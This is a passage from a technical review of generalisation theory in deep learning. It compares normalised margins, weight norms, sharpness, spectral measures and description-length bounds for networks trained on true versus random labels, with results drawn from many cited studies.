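CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 with random labels are different tasks, but their normalised margins are similar. Bartlett and colleagues concluded that, by this measure, CIFAR-100 is just as difficult as CIFAR-10 with random labels. They called this consistent with the large test error they observed on CIFAR-100.

A network with a large test error can still do much better than guessing, which is wrong 99% of the time when there are 100 classes. In *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Graf, Zeng and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 without batch normalisation or data augmentation, and its test error was 54%. Barz and Denzler, in *Do we train on test data?*, measured much lower error rates, between 17% and 28%, for six more refined convolutional designs. About a tenth of the CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates or close variants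 in the dataset, but replacing these images raised the error rates by only 2.7 percentage points on average.

So, measured by normalised margin, a task with a great deal of learnable structure looks as difficult as one with none. This is consistent with the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on test error, so two networks with the same limit can have different errors. But it means the normalised margin cannot be used to compare difficulty across datasets.

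The number of classes probably accounts for part of the anomaly. A margin compares the correct class with the highest-scoring incorrect one, and each image has 99 incorrect classes in CIFAR-100, compared with nine in CIFAR-10. The bound has no explicit term for the number of classes, which Bartlett and colleagues counted as an advantage, so the divisor does not directly adjust for this difference. CIFAR-100 also has only 500 training images per class, while CIFAR-10 has 5,000, according to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.

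Moving from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 changes the images as well as the labels, so one cannot attribute the whole shift in margins to finer categories. Barz and Denzler state that the datasets share neither images nor classes, although both come from the same collection of 80 million small images. Bartlett and colleagues mistakenly wrote that the two datasets use the same images and that merging the 100 classes into ten groups gives CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 does have a coarser grouping, but it consists of 20 superclasses, such as "flowers" and "household furniture".

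In *The role of invariance in spectral complexity-based generalization bounds*, Pitas, Loukas and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem within CIFAR-10. They built three datasets, each with 10,000 training and 10,000 test images. The first held ordinary CIFAR-10 images. In the second, half of the images were shifted copies of the other half, and in the third, half were slightly warped copies. They trained a small convolutional network on each dataset and recorded its generalisation gap and its spectral complexity divided by the margin after every epoch. At the same measured complexity, the gap was largest for the ordinary images, smaller with warped copies and smallest with shifted ones. Convolutional networks respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture, so shifted copies give them little more to learn. The norms of the weight matrices do not reflect this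 advantage.

### What the plots can support

All of this evidence consists of plotted curves from one architecture trained with one optimiser. A peer reviewer of the paper by Bartlett and colleagues asked for scales on the axes, because without them it was hard to tell whether two distributions were further apart in one plot than in another. The same reviewer wanted to see networks of very different design compared by test error and normalised margin. Bartlett and colleagues replied that spectral complexity allows such comparisons, and that this was part of the reason they sought a bound without explicit dependence on the number of layers. The published experiments still use only AlexNet.

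Because the experiments used only one optimiser, they also cannot show whether SGD is responsible for the result. Bartlett and colleagues listed an analysis of SGD among their open problems, and speculated that its solutions might be well behaved in ways other than having large margins, which could lead to sharper bounds. They were less cautious in their conference abstract, writing that the margin distribution "accurately predicts the difficulty of deep learning tasks", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-100 result.

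Graf and colleagues examined whether networks need the complexity they end up with. The capacity measure they derived belongs to the same family, includes the margin, and accounts for convolutions and residual connections. They trained their residual network on three datasets of increasing difficulty, the hardest being Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes. In further runs, they limited each layer's Lipschitz constant and its distance from its starting weights by moving the weights back towards the permitted region after every fifteenth SGD step. The table gives the results for the tightest limits that did not increase test error.

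| Dataset | Capacity, no limits | Test error, no limits | Capacity, with limits | Test error, with limits | Training error, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 24% | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 21% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 54% | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 52% | 36% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 62% | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 62% | 41% |

The runs without limits reproduce the 2017 pattern on a more modern network. Measured capacity rises with difficulty, by a factor of 4,500 from the easiest dataset to the hardest. With limits, the factor is only about five, and test error is no worse. Most of the capacity that tracked difficulty was therefore unnecessary for predicting new images. This weakens the idea that SGD picks a predictor just complex enough for its task. It does not refute the idea for interpolating networks, because the limited networks no longer fitted all their training examples,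 and the extra capacity may be needed to fit the last few, which are the hardest to fit.

### When normalised margins track test error within a run

Bartlett and colleagues compared finished networks across tasks. Another question is whether normalised margins follow test error during training on a single task. A 1999 result by the statistician Leo Breiman gives reason to doubt that they do. He designed a boosting algorithm that produced larger margins across the whole training set than AdaBoost, the standard method, but had a higher test error. Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks*, looked for the same effect in deep networks. They divided the margins by an estimate of the product of spectral norms, without the correction factor.

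The basic example was a network with five convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomly permuted. With 50 channels per layer, it had about 93,000 weights. Its training error fell to zero, but its test error began to rise after about ten epochs, as the network started to memorise the wrong labels. Small normalised margins kept improving throughout, but large ones began to shrink at around the tenth epoch, because fitting the mislabelled examples reduced the network's confidence on the easy ones. The share of training examples with a normalised margin below 9.8 therefore reached its minimum near the point where test error did, so the training data alone could have been used to decide when to stop.

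With 400 channels and 5.8 million weights, the normalised margins no longer signalled the rise in test error. Test error rose in a similar way, but the large and small margins both kept improving, because the network could now fit the wrong labels without losing confidence on other examples.

Size alone does not determine which of these happens. When Zhu and colleagues trained the 400-channel network on CIFAR-100, it behaved like the small one, and some large margins again shrank. The margins of a residual network with 11 million weights did not track test error on CIFAR-100 but did on Mini-ImageNet, a harder dataset. AlexNet's margins tracked test error on both. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training margins predict test error only when the network's capacity roughly matches the complexity of the data. They judge this match by whether the large margins shrink, not by the number of weights.

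Part of the failure comes from how they estimated the spectral norms. Their standard method used an upper bound that was quick to compute, which gave products between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹. A more accurate method gave about 10³ for the same networks. The accurate estimate grew faster during training, which lowered the large margins and extended the range of networks for which the margins could serve as a warning, but it did not remove the problem. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels corrupted, test error had two low points. The normalised margins, computed with the accurate method, identified both, but they were larger at the second, where test error was higher.

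## What other complexity measures show on true and random labels

If SGD finds simpler predictors when the labels are easier to predict, the difference should appear in more than one complexity measure. Several groups have compared networks trained on true and random labels using other norms, the sharpness of the loss and the spectra of weight matrices. Most of these measures are higher with random labels, and the exceptions help to show what a measure has to correct for.

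### Four norms divided by the margin

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues made the broadest early comparison in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017). They trained a VGG network, a deep convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 subsets of increasing size, with true and with random labels, and reached zero training error in every case.

They then computed four norms of the weights and divided each by the square of the margin. They defined a network's margin as the 5th percentile of the margins of its training examples, so that a few extreme examples could not determine it. Other cut-offs between 0.1% and 10% made almost no difference.

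The table gives the four norms for the two-layer network used earlier to compute spectral complexity, and for the same network with an idle hidden unit. Both versions have the same margins, so only the norms matter. A path runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to one output.

| Norm | How to compute it | Original network | Idle unit added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₂ norm | Add up the squared weights in each layer, then multiply the layers' totals | 50 | 1,050 |
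| ℓ₁-path norm | Multiply the absolute weights along each path, add up the paths and square the total | 49 | 49 |
| ℓ₂-path norm | Multiply the squared weights along each path and add up the paths | 37 | 37 |
| Spectral norm | Multiply the layers' squared spectral norms | 36 | 909 |

The idle unit does not affect the path norms because every path through it contains a weight of zero. The norms also stay the same when a unit's incoming weights are divided by a positive constant and its outgoing weights are multiplied by the same constant.

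Neyshabur and colleagues predicted that a good complexity measure would be much lower for networks trained on true labels than for those trained on random labels, and would grow more slowly as the training set grows. Each randomly labelled example is a separate fact to memorise, so complexity should rise almost in proportion to the number of examples. A network that has captured the true relation between images and classes should need little extra complexity to fit more examples.

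All four norms were higher with random labels than with true labels, and the gap widened as the training set grew, most clearly for the ℓ₂ norm and the ℓ₂-path norm. The published comparison plots the curves but does not test whether growth on random labels was close to linear.

These results support the pattern Bartlett and colleagues found, on a different architecture and without their correction factor. But all four norms come from the same trained networks and share the same margins, so they are not independent confirmations.

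Smoothness alone does not seem to explain the good generalisation. Given only a network's Lipschitz constant C and its margin γ, the best available upper bound on capacity grows as (C/γ)ⁿ, where n is the number of input dimensions. For full-size CIFAR-10 images, n is 3,072, so doubling C would multiply the bound by 2³⁰⁷². The norm-based bounds avoid this exponential growth in n because they also use the network's layered structure.

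### Sharpness fails without a norm

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Neyshabur and colleagues tested a version that takes the worst case:

sharpness = max over v of [ L(w + v) − L(w) ], with |vᵢ| ≤ α(|wᵢ| + 1) for every weight i.

Here L is the training loss, w is the list of weights, and v is the change to them. With α set to 0.0005, a weight of 1 could move by up to 0.001.

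Networks trained on random labels were sharper than those trained on true labels in the larger cases, as expected, but less sharp in the smaller cases. The paper's text attributes the reversal to smaller networks, but the caption describes a single VGG design trained on subsets of the data, so "smaller" may refer to the training set. Sharpness also did poorly when randomly labelled examples were added to a correctly labelled training set.

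The measure's weakness is that rescaling a network's layers can change its sharpness without changing any prediction. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore paired sharpness with a norm, using a PAC-Bayes bound. If every weight receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average test loss ≤ L(w) + expected sharpness + 4√( ( ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ) ) / m ).

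Expected sharpness is the average rise in training loss that the noise causes, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and m is the number of training examples. Doubling σ cuts the norm term ‖w‖²/(2σ²) to a quarter but raises expected sharpness, so a low value of either means little unless one also knows the other.

The best σ depends on how the bound combines the two quantities, and Neyshabur and colleagues were not confident that the bound balances them correctly. They instead varied the amount of noise and plotted a curve of expected sharpness against the norm term for each network. Larger weights received more noise, and the norm term scaled each weight accordingly. The curves for true labels were much lower. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, networks trained on random labels had a larger norm term. The random-label curves also shifted more as the training set grew, which is consistent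 with the second prediction.

Later studies used measures of sharpness that do not depend on the scale of the weights. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) reports results for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with anywhere from none to all of the labels random. Normalised sharpness tended to be higher in networks that had fitted more random labels. The networks were trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, so the pattern is not limited to plain SGD. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports the same pattern for two other scale-independent measures, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness. Both were substantially higher after training on partly randomised data, averaged over 100 random starts for each level of randomisation.

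Even so, low sharpness does not guarantee good generalisation. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) proves that, under a condition on the positions of the training inputs, a sufficiently wide network can memorise its training set and still be as flat as any interpolating solution, while another equally flat solution generalises well. The experiments therefore describe the solutions that training usually reaches and do not show that flat solutions must be simple.

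### Wider networks

Neyshabur and colleagues also kept the labels fixed and changed the size of the network. They trained two-layer perceptrons on MNIST without explicit regularisation. Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the training data, but networks with more units had lower test error. A measure that explains generalisation should therefore fall as the network gets wider.

The norms divided by the margin fell only up to 128 hidden units, beyond which the ℓ₂ norm and the ℓ₁-path norm rose. The ℓ₂-path norm looked more promising, but its bound also contains the number of hidden units, and with this factor included it no longer explained the improvement. The bound based on the spectral norm has the same problem, and the spectral norm itself increased somewhat beyond 512 units. The curves of sharpness against the norm term also stopped improving at 128 units.

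Most of these measures separated networks trained on true labels from networks trained on random labels, but none explained why the widest networks generalised best. Separating them is much easier because the two kinds of network differ in test error by tens of percentage points.

### Curvature and margin loss as label noise rises

Comparing only true with fully random labels leaves out the cases in between. Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, raised the share of random labels from 0% to 50%. Their bound applies to the trained network itself, not to a noisy copy, and has three main parts. One is the margin loss, the share of training examples with margins below a threshold. Another is the squared distance of the weights from a fixed reference point, which was zero in these experiments. The third is

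effective curvature = Σⱼ ln( max(Hⱼ, 1/σ²) / (1/σ²) ),

where Hⱼ is the curvature of the training loss along weight j, or how fast the slope changes as that weight moves. The constant σ² is fixed before training. A weight with a curvature below 1/σ² adds nothing to the sum, and one with ten times that curvature adds ln 10, or about 2.3.

The main experiment used ReLU networks with 128 units per hidden layer and about 168,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, with 30 runs at each level of label noise. Effective curvature, weight size and margin loss all rose with the share of random labels, as did test error, while training error stayed at zero. The pattern also held for a shallower network and for smaller batches.

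Effective curvature was less informative on CIFAR-10. In two of the three experiments, it was zero with both no random labels and 15% random labels, presumably because no weight's curvature had crossed the threshold. It rose at higher noise levels, but it could not distinguish clean labels from mildly noisy ones. These experiments also used only 1,000 images, a fiftieth of the full training set.

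### Spectra and rank

A norm reduces a weight matrix to a single size, while the matrix's spectrum of singular values shows how strongly it stretches inputs in each of a set of perpendicular directions. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, examined the eigenvalues of WᵀW/m, where W is a weight matrix with m rows. These are the squared singular values of W divided by m. If W were a large matrix of independent random numbers, almost all of these eigenvalues would fall within a range given by the Marchenko–Pastur law. Loftus counted every eigenvalue above that range as an outlier.

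The table shows results for the 512-unit input layer of a perceptron trained on MNIST. The tail index describes the largest tenth of the eigenvalues, and a lower value means a few of them are much larger than the rest. Both trained networks fitted more than 99% of their training labels.

| Property | Before training | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlying eigenvalues | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
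| Tail index | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Effective rank, scaled | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Test accuracy | – | 98.3% | 9.9% |

The percentages correspond to 33 outliers with true labels and 389 with shuffled ones. Loftus argues that separating ten classes takes only a few directions, whereas thousands of arbitrary labels have no common structure, so memorising them changes the matrix in many directions. The argument is informal, but the difference persisted when Loftus compared the two networks at the same training loss instead of at the end of training.

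The effective rank seems to contradict this. It measures how evenly the total is spread across the eigenvalues. If pᵢ is an eigenvalue's share of the total, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Loftus divided this by the size of the matrix, so the result is 1 when all eigenvalues are equal and close to 0 when one dominates. In the table it is lower for shuffled labels, but the 2026 thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports higher rank for random labels.

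A matrix can have more outliers than another and still have a lower effective rank, because the outlier count measures how many eigenvalues are large, while effective rank measures how equal the eigenvalues are. Suppose a matrix has four eigenvalues and any above 2 counts as an outlier. The eigenvalues 10, 1, 1 and 1 include one outlier and give a scaled effective rank of 0.55. The eigenvalues 60, 10, 3 and 1 include three outliers, but the largest is so much larger than the rest that the scaled effective rank is only 0.47.

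Loftus and the thesis also define effective rank differently. The thesis computes the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ from the singular values, not their squares, and divides it by the number of singular values without exponentiating it first. The two definitions can in principle order a pair of matrices differently.

But the definition cannot be the whole explanation, because Loftus found both orders with a single definition. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the scaled effective rank of the first fully connected layer started at about 0.98 and fell to 0.691 with true labels but only to 0.933 with shuffled ones. The thesis reports the same order, also for layers inside the network. Those layers come from a four-layer perceptron and a VGG network, both trained on CIFAR-10, and from a recurrent network for speech recognition, which did not memorise all of its random labels.

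These results do not conflict, because they come from different layers. Random labels gave a lower effective rank in the input layer of one network and a higher rank in later layers of others. Any claim about how effective rank changes with label noise therefore has to specify the layer. The comparisons also differ in dataset and architecture, so they do not prove that a layer's position causes the reversal. A direct test would measure the input and middle layers of the same network, using the same definition of effective rank.

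The structure of the input data may explain why the first layer behaves differently. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, showed mathematically that training on random labels aligns the main directions of the weights with those in which the data vary most. MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so this alignment could make the input layer's spectrum uneven and lower its effective rank.

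A third quantity, also called effective rank, behaves like the rank of the inner layers. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) tracks the effective rank of the tangent kernel, a matrix that records how similarly the network's outputs for different examples respond to small changes in the weights. Early in training, for a VGG network on CIFAR-10, the effective rank fell to less than 10% of its initial value with true labels and to less than 20% when half of the labels were random.

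Lowering rank may itself reduce memorisation. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) tests a penalty on the sum of a matrix's singular values, which lowers its effective rank. With 60% of the MNIST training labels replaced at random, networks with this penalty did 17.78 percentage points better than those with ordinary weight decay, and they memorised fewer corrupted labels.

Loftus also tested how well each measure predicts test accuracy when only the amount of label noise changes. He trained the MNIST perceptron three times at each of 21 noise levels and predicted the accuracy at each level from the other 20. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the prediction is worse than always guessing the average.

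| Measure | Score as label noise varies |
|---|---|
| Tail index of a middle layer | 0.984 |
| Effective rank of the same layer | 0.750 |
| Frobenius norm of the best single layer | 0.149 |
| Length of all the weights together | 0.044 |
| Product of spectral norms | Below 0 |

Loftus did not divide the norms by the margin, which may partly explain spectral complexity's poor result in the last row. If the scores assume a linear relation, they also penalise a product that grows by a large factor, even if it rises steadily. The tail index did well only when the labels changed. With clean labels and 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, its score fell to 0.167, and no other measure exceeded 0.219.

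### An added head that predicts random labels

The remaining measure works without corrupting the main task's labels. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave each training image an additional random label and attached an extra output layer, or head, to predict it. Errors on the random labels changed only the head, so the main network learned only from the true labels. If the head succeeds, the features learned from the true labels must still distinguish individual images.

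On ImageNet, the experiment used a vision transformer and 100,000 different random labels, so about 13 images shared each label. By the end of training, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001% for guessing. A head attached to an untrained network failed, so the main training must have created the features that made these predictions possible. On CIFAR-100, with 10,000 random labels, accuracy reached 100% once the network was wide enough.

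The transformer's task was to sort images into 1,000 classes, but its features contained enough detail to sort most of them into 100,000 arbitrary groups. This complicates the idea that true labels lead to a predictor only as complex as its task. Some of the extra detail may help to fit unusual training images. The score also depends on the size of the head, so it doesn't measure the main network alone.

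The main network always trained on the true labels, so this design does not directly compare true and random labels. The closest test used ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomised. Becker and colleagues penalised the main network whenever the head succeeded. Training accuracy fell on the wrong labels but stayed high on the correct ones, which suggests that memorising noise depends more heavily on the features the head detects than learning correct labels does.

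A lower score did not always mean better generalisation. With clean labels, the penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues suggest that when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds of image, memorising individual examples can help.

### Which measures order the labels correctly

Under ordinary training, norms divided by the margin correctly ranked networks fitted to random labels as more complex than those fitted to true labels, as did sharpness corrected for scale. Even these norms can fail when the training method changes. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested four measures on networks trained on images altered to mislead them. By three of the measures, including norm-based ones, networks fitted to random labels could appear less complex than those fitted to true labels. The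 flatness of the loss when the weights change was more reliable.

| Measure | Source | Higher with random labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Four norms divided by the margin | Neyshabur and colleagues | Yes |
| Worst-case sharpness alone | Neyshabur and colleagues | Only in the larger cases |
| Sharpness plotted against a norm term | Neyshabur and colleagues | Yes |
| Normalised sharpness | *Normalized Flat Minima* | Usually |
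| Effective curvature | Banerjee and colleagues | Yes, but it can miss mild noise |
| Share of outlying eigenvalues | Loftus | Yes, in the layers reported |
| Effective rank of inner layers | *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* | Yes |
| Effective rank of the input layer | Loftus | No |
| Accuracy of a random-label head | Becker and colleagues | Not directly compared |

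## How much complexity do random labels force on any method?

By most measures, predictors fit to random labels are more complex. Part of this extra complexity would appear with any fitting method, so that part isn't evidence that SGD selects simple predictors.

Suppose every label in the training and test data is equally likely to be any of ten classes, regardless of its image. Any prediction a network makes for a new image then has a one in ten chance of being correct. Its expected test error is therefore 90%, whether its weights came from SGD or any other method.

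### A floor from the margin bound

Theorem 1.1, the margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues, holds whatever method found the weights. With a test error of 0.9, one can rearrange it as a lower limit on its complexity term:

complexity term ≥ 0.9 − (share of training examples with margin ≤ γ) − (allowance for chance).

With 50,000 examples, a failure probability of 1%, and limits on the norms set in advance, the allowance is about 0.02. If 99% of the examples have margins above γ, the complexity term must be at least 0.87.

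Similarly, in any valid bound of this kind, the complexity term cannot be much smaller than the generalisation gap it limits, so a network with a large gap must have a large complexity term. Some correlation between the two is therefore built into the measure. The AlexNet that Zhang and colleagues trained on true CIFAR-10 labels had a test error of 24%, which gives a floor of about 0.21 under the same assumptions.

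But the bound is so loose that these floors are very low. The complexity term for full-size CIFAR-10 images includes a factor of at least 6,800, so a value of 0.87 rules out only networks whose normalised margins nearly all exceed about 7,800. For the network with 24% test error, the corresponding figure is about 32,000. Below these limits, the theorem allows either network to have the larger margins.

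*Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network trained on random labels can have larger normalised margins than one trained on true labels. They trained pairs of multilayer perceptrons on 1,000 MNIST images, one with true labels and one with random labels, using a squared loss that pushed every margin towards a chosen target. With no constraint on the weights, the true-label network had the larger spectrally normalised margins, as in 2017. When they fixed the size of each layer's weights and set a target of 100 for the random labels and 1 for the true ones, the random-label network had the larger normalised margins, although its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the true-label network.

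This comparison shows that networks fitted to random labels can have larger normalised margins than some networks fitted to true labels, so the order that Bartlett and colleagues observed is not mathematically necessary. Because the targets were unequal, it doesn't show that random labels are as easy to fit with large margins as true ones.

A much tighter bound may have to be lower for true labels than for random labels. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) reports PAC-Bayes bounds for a two-class task. With true labels, the bound on test error was at most 0.23 for every network. With random labels, any classifier has a test error of about 0.5, so a valid bound must be at least about that high. A bound for true labels that is below 0.5 will therefore be lower than the one for random labels, so the informative result is the low value on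 true labels.

### A floor on the Lipschitz constant

Random labels also set a floor for the Lipschitz constant itself. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved this for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units. The n inputs come from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and the labels are random signs. With high probability, every network with m hidden units that fits the labels satisfies

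Lipschitz constant ≥ c √( n / (m ln(Cmnd)) ),

where c and C are constants. The weights can have any size, and the training method plays no part.

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) gives the basic argument. When the input dimension d is high, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on most inputs, so it cannot be close to +1 on a large share of them and close to −1 on another. If the function is fixed before the labels are drawn, its chance of matching n random signs is therefore tiny. The chance that at least one of N such functions matches is at most N times larger, which is still small unless L reaches about √(nd/ln N). For a network with p weights of moderate size, ln N is roughly p. A two-layer network with m hidden units has about md weights, so L must reach about √(n/m).

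The lower bound falls as the network gets wider. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of hidden units halves it. Very wide networks can memorise random labels without becoming steep. Shmalo also constructed a network with 2n hidden units that fits random labels on well-separated inputs with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n.

The result does not apply directly to the AlexNet of 2017. Photographs follow neither of Shmalo's input distributions, and the law can fail for three-layer networks if their weights are large enough. The law also requires that the inputs not fully determine the labels. If the image determines the label, as it nearly does for the true classes, the law gives no lower bound.

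### Counting descriptions

Description length gives a lower bound on complexity that does not depend on the choice of norm. A random choice among ten classes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits to record, so 50,000 random labels take about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. A different code can give much shorter descriptions to only a small fraction of labellings, because there are fewer than 2^(k+1) descriptions of k bits or fewer, but 10^50,000 possible labellings, or about 2^166,096. Fewer than one labelling in 500,000 can therefore have a description 20 or more bits shorter than 166,096.

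A network that fits the labels also encodes them, because anyone with the images can run it to recover the labels. For almost every random labelling, describing the network must therefore take at least about 166,000 bits, minus the fixed length of the program that runs it.

The same count gives a floor for the partly random labels in Zhang and colleagues' series. One replacement in ten picks the original class again, so a replacement probability of 0.5 changes 45% of the labels. Even someone who has the images and all the true labels needs extra information to reconstruct the noisy ones. If q is the share of labels that change, the average cost per label is

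−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) + q log₂ 9 bits.

The first two terms record which labels changed, and the last records what they changed to. The table gives the totals for 50,000 images.

| Probability of replacement | Labels that change | Bits needed for the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 36,000 |
| 0.25 | 22.5% | 74,000 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 121,000 |
| 1 | 90% | 166,000 |

An interpolating network must contain this information, whatever method trained it. Minimum description length therefore rises steadily with label noise, even if the training method has no preference for simplicity.

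This minimum, too, is far below the networks' capacity. The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained had about 1.2 million weights, which take up 38 million bits at 32 bits each, some 230 times the minimum for fully random labels. SGD could have used far more of that space than the labels required, so the minimum does not predict the complexity of the network that SGD returned.

As expected, networks fitted to a larger share of random labels needed more bits after compression with a standard tool, according to *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018). Setting half of the weights to zero barely reduced training accuracy, even with completely random labels. When more weights were set to zero, accuracy fell sooner in the networks with noisier labels.

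True labels can require far less complexity than random ones. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) restricted training to a small random subspace of the possible weights and then rounded the weights to a few values. For MNIST, this produced a network of 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits, with a test error of at most 11.6% at 95% confidence. By the counting argument, a network that fits random labels on MNIST's 60,000 training images would need about 145,000 bits even if it could get 12% of the labels wrong. In the same paper, any compressed network that could fit shuffled CIFAR-10 labels was larger than the training data.

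Accurate networks with short descriptions therefore exist for true MNIST labels. But this training method was designed to find them, so its success doesn't show that ordinary SGD finds them too.

### From description length to weight norm

Description length and the size of the weights are different senses of complexity, but a recent theorem links them for one kind of network. No other computable way of measuring description length can improve on Kolmogorov complexity, the length K(f) of the shortest program for a function f, by more than an additive constant, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that

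minimum of Σᵢ |θᵢ|^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f) as K(f) → ∞.

The minimum is over all networks of this kind that compute f. The θᵢ are the weights, each a whole-number multiple of a fixed step δ, and p is at least 1. The symbol ~ means the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. With p = 2, the left side is the sum of the squared weights, measured in units of δ².

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left side, so a network with a small norm has few non-zero weights. If there are N, a program can list their positions using about log₂ N bits for each, record their values and simulate the network. The other half turns a program into a network by writing the program as a pattern of zero and non-zero entries in a weight matrix, then adding a comparatively small circuit that reads the pattern and carries out the instructions.

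The theorem applies to looped transformers, which run the same block of layers repeatedly and have a memory that grows as they run, so they can carry out any computation that a computer can. AlexNet runs a fixed number of steps and has no such memory.

The theorem is also only asymptotic. For a program of n bits, Musat's construction stores about log₂ n − 4 log₂ log₂ n bits in the position of each non-zero weight. When the program is 166,000 bits long, that is less than one bit per weight, whereas the limiting formula implies about 17. The theorem therefore gives no usable estimate of the minimum norm for random CIFAR-10 labels.

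For networks that meet the conditions, the theorem strengthens the case that random labels raise complexity under any method. If fitting random labels requires a long program, it also requires a large norm. But the theorem is about the smallest possible norm, and Musat does not analyse whether training gets close to it. He also found no matching result for random weights. When the weights are drawn independently from one distribution and the network grows without limit, either small-norm networks become vanishingly rare or almost all networks never produce any output.

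### Complex fits of true labels

These arguments show that any predictor that fits random labels must be complicated, but they allow both simple and complicated predictors to fit true labels. Evidence that SGD selects simple predictors must therefore come from true labels. It requires showing that complicated networks can fit the same labels, and giving some reason to think that SGD could have reached one of them.

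Neyshabur and colleagues produced complicated fits by training a VGG network on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a "confusion set" of randomly labelled ones. They varied the size of the confusion set, and every network fitted all 10,000 correct labels. As the confusion set grew, test error rose, and so did the norms divided by the margin.

The experiment shows that networks can fit the same true labels perfectly and still differ widely in complexity and test error. The norms helped predict which networks would generalise. However, each extra random label adds 3.32 bits to the minimum description, so any method would produce part of the rise in complexity. The experiment also doesn't explain why SGD avoids the complicated fits when the confusion set is absent, because removing the set changes the loss that SGD minimises. Neyshabur and colleagues listed how the optimiser keeps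 complexity low as a major unresolved issue.

The link between complexity and test error in this design also depends on leaving the norms free to grow. Farhang and colleagues trained two networks on the same 500 MNIST images, giving one of them 1,000 extra images with random labels. They fixed the size of the weights in both and set the same target for the margins. On the 500 shared images, the normalised margins were very similar, but test accuracy was 81% without the extra images and 35% with them. (They normalised by the Frobenius norm here, not by spectral complexity.)

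Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, came closer to testing SGD itself, because their final stage of training used only true labels. They first trained a network on several copies of each image, giving each copy a random label and blanking out some of its pixels. They then continued training from those weights with the true labels. The table shows the test accuracy (%) of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was essentially 100% in every case.

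| Method in the final stage | Random starting weights | Starting weights fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Plain SGD can therefore end at a poor fit to the true labels. In a 50-layer version of the network, these poor fits also had larger norms than the fits from random starting weights. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, removed almost all of the difference in accuracy by itself. Bartlett and colleagues used plain SGD, for which the starting weights mattered most.

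*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) gives a reason SGD can get stuck. Once the training loss is at its minimum on every example, every gradient is zero, so choosing different batches adds no randomness. SGD then stays where it is, however complex the network. With cross-entropy, the gradients never reach zero, but they become very small.

These results rule out the strong claim that plain SGD finds a simple fit from any starting point, but not the weaker claim that it does so from the usual random start. Liu and colleagues provide suggestive evidence for the weaker claim. They measured the distance from a random start to the final weights and divided it by the size of the final weights. For the 18-layer network, this ratio was 0.95 for the ordinary fit and 0.88 for the poor one. The poor fit was therefore not unusually far away, although dividing by the final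 weights makes a network with large weights look closer than it is. Plain SGD from random weights still reached the better fit consistently, with test accuracy varying by only about 0.2 percentage points over five runs. Either its updates steer it away from complicated fits, or simple fits are so much more common that even random sampling would usually find one.

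## How gradient descent could favour simple fits

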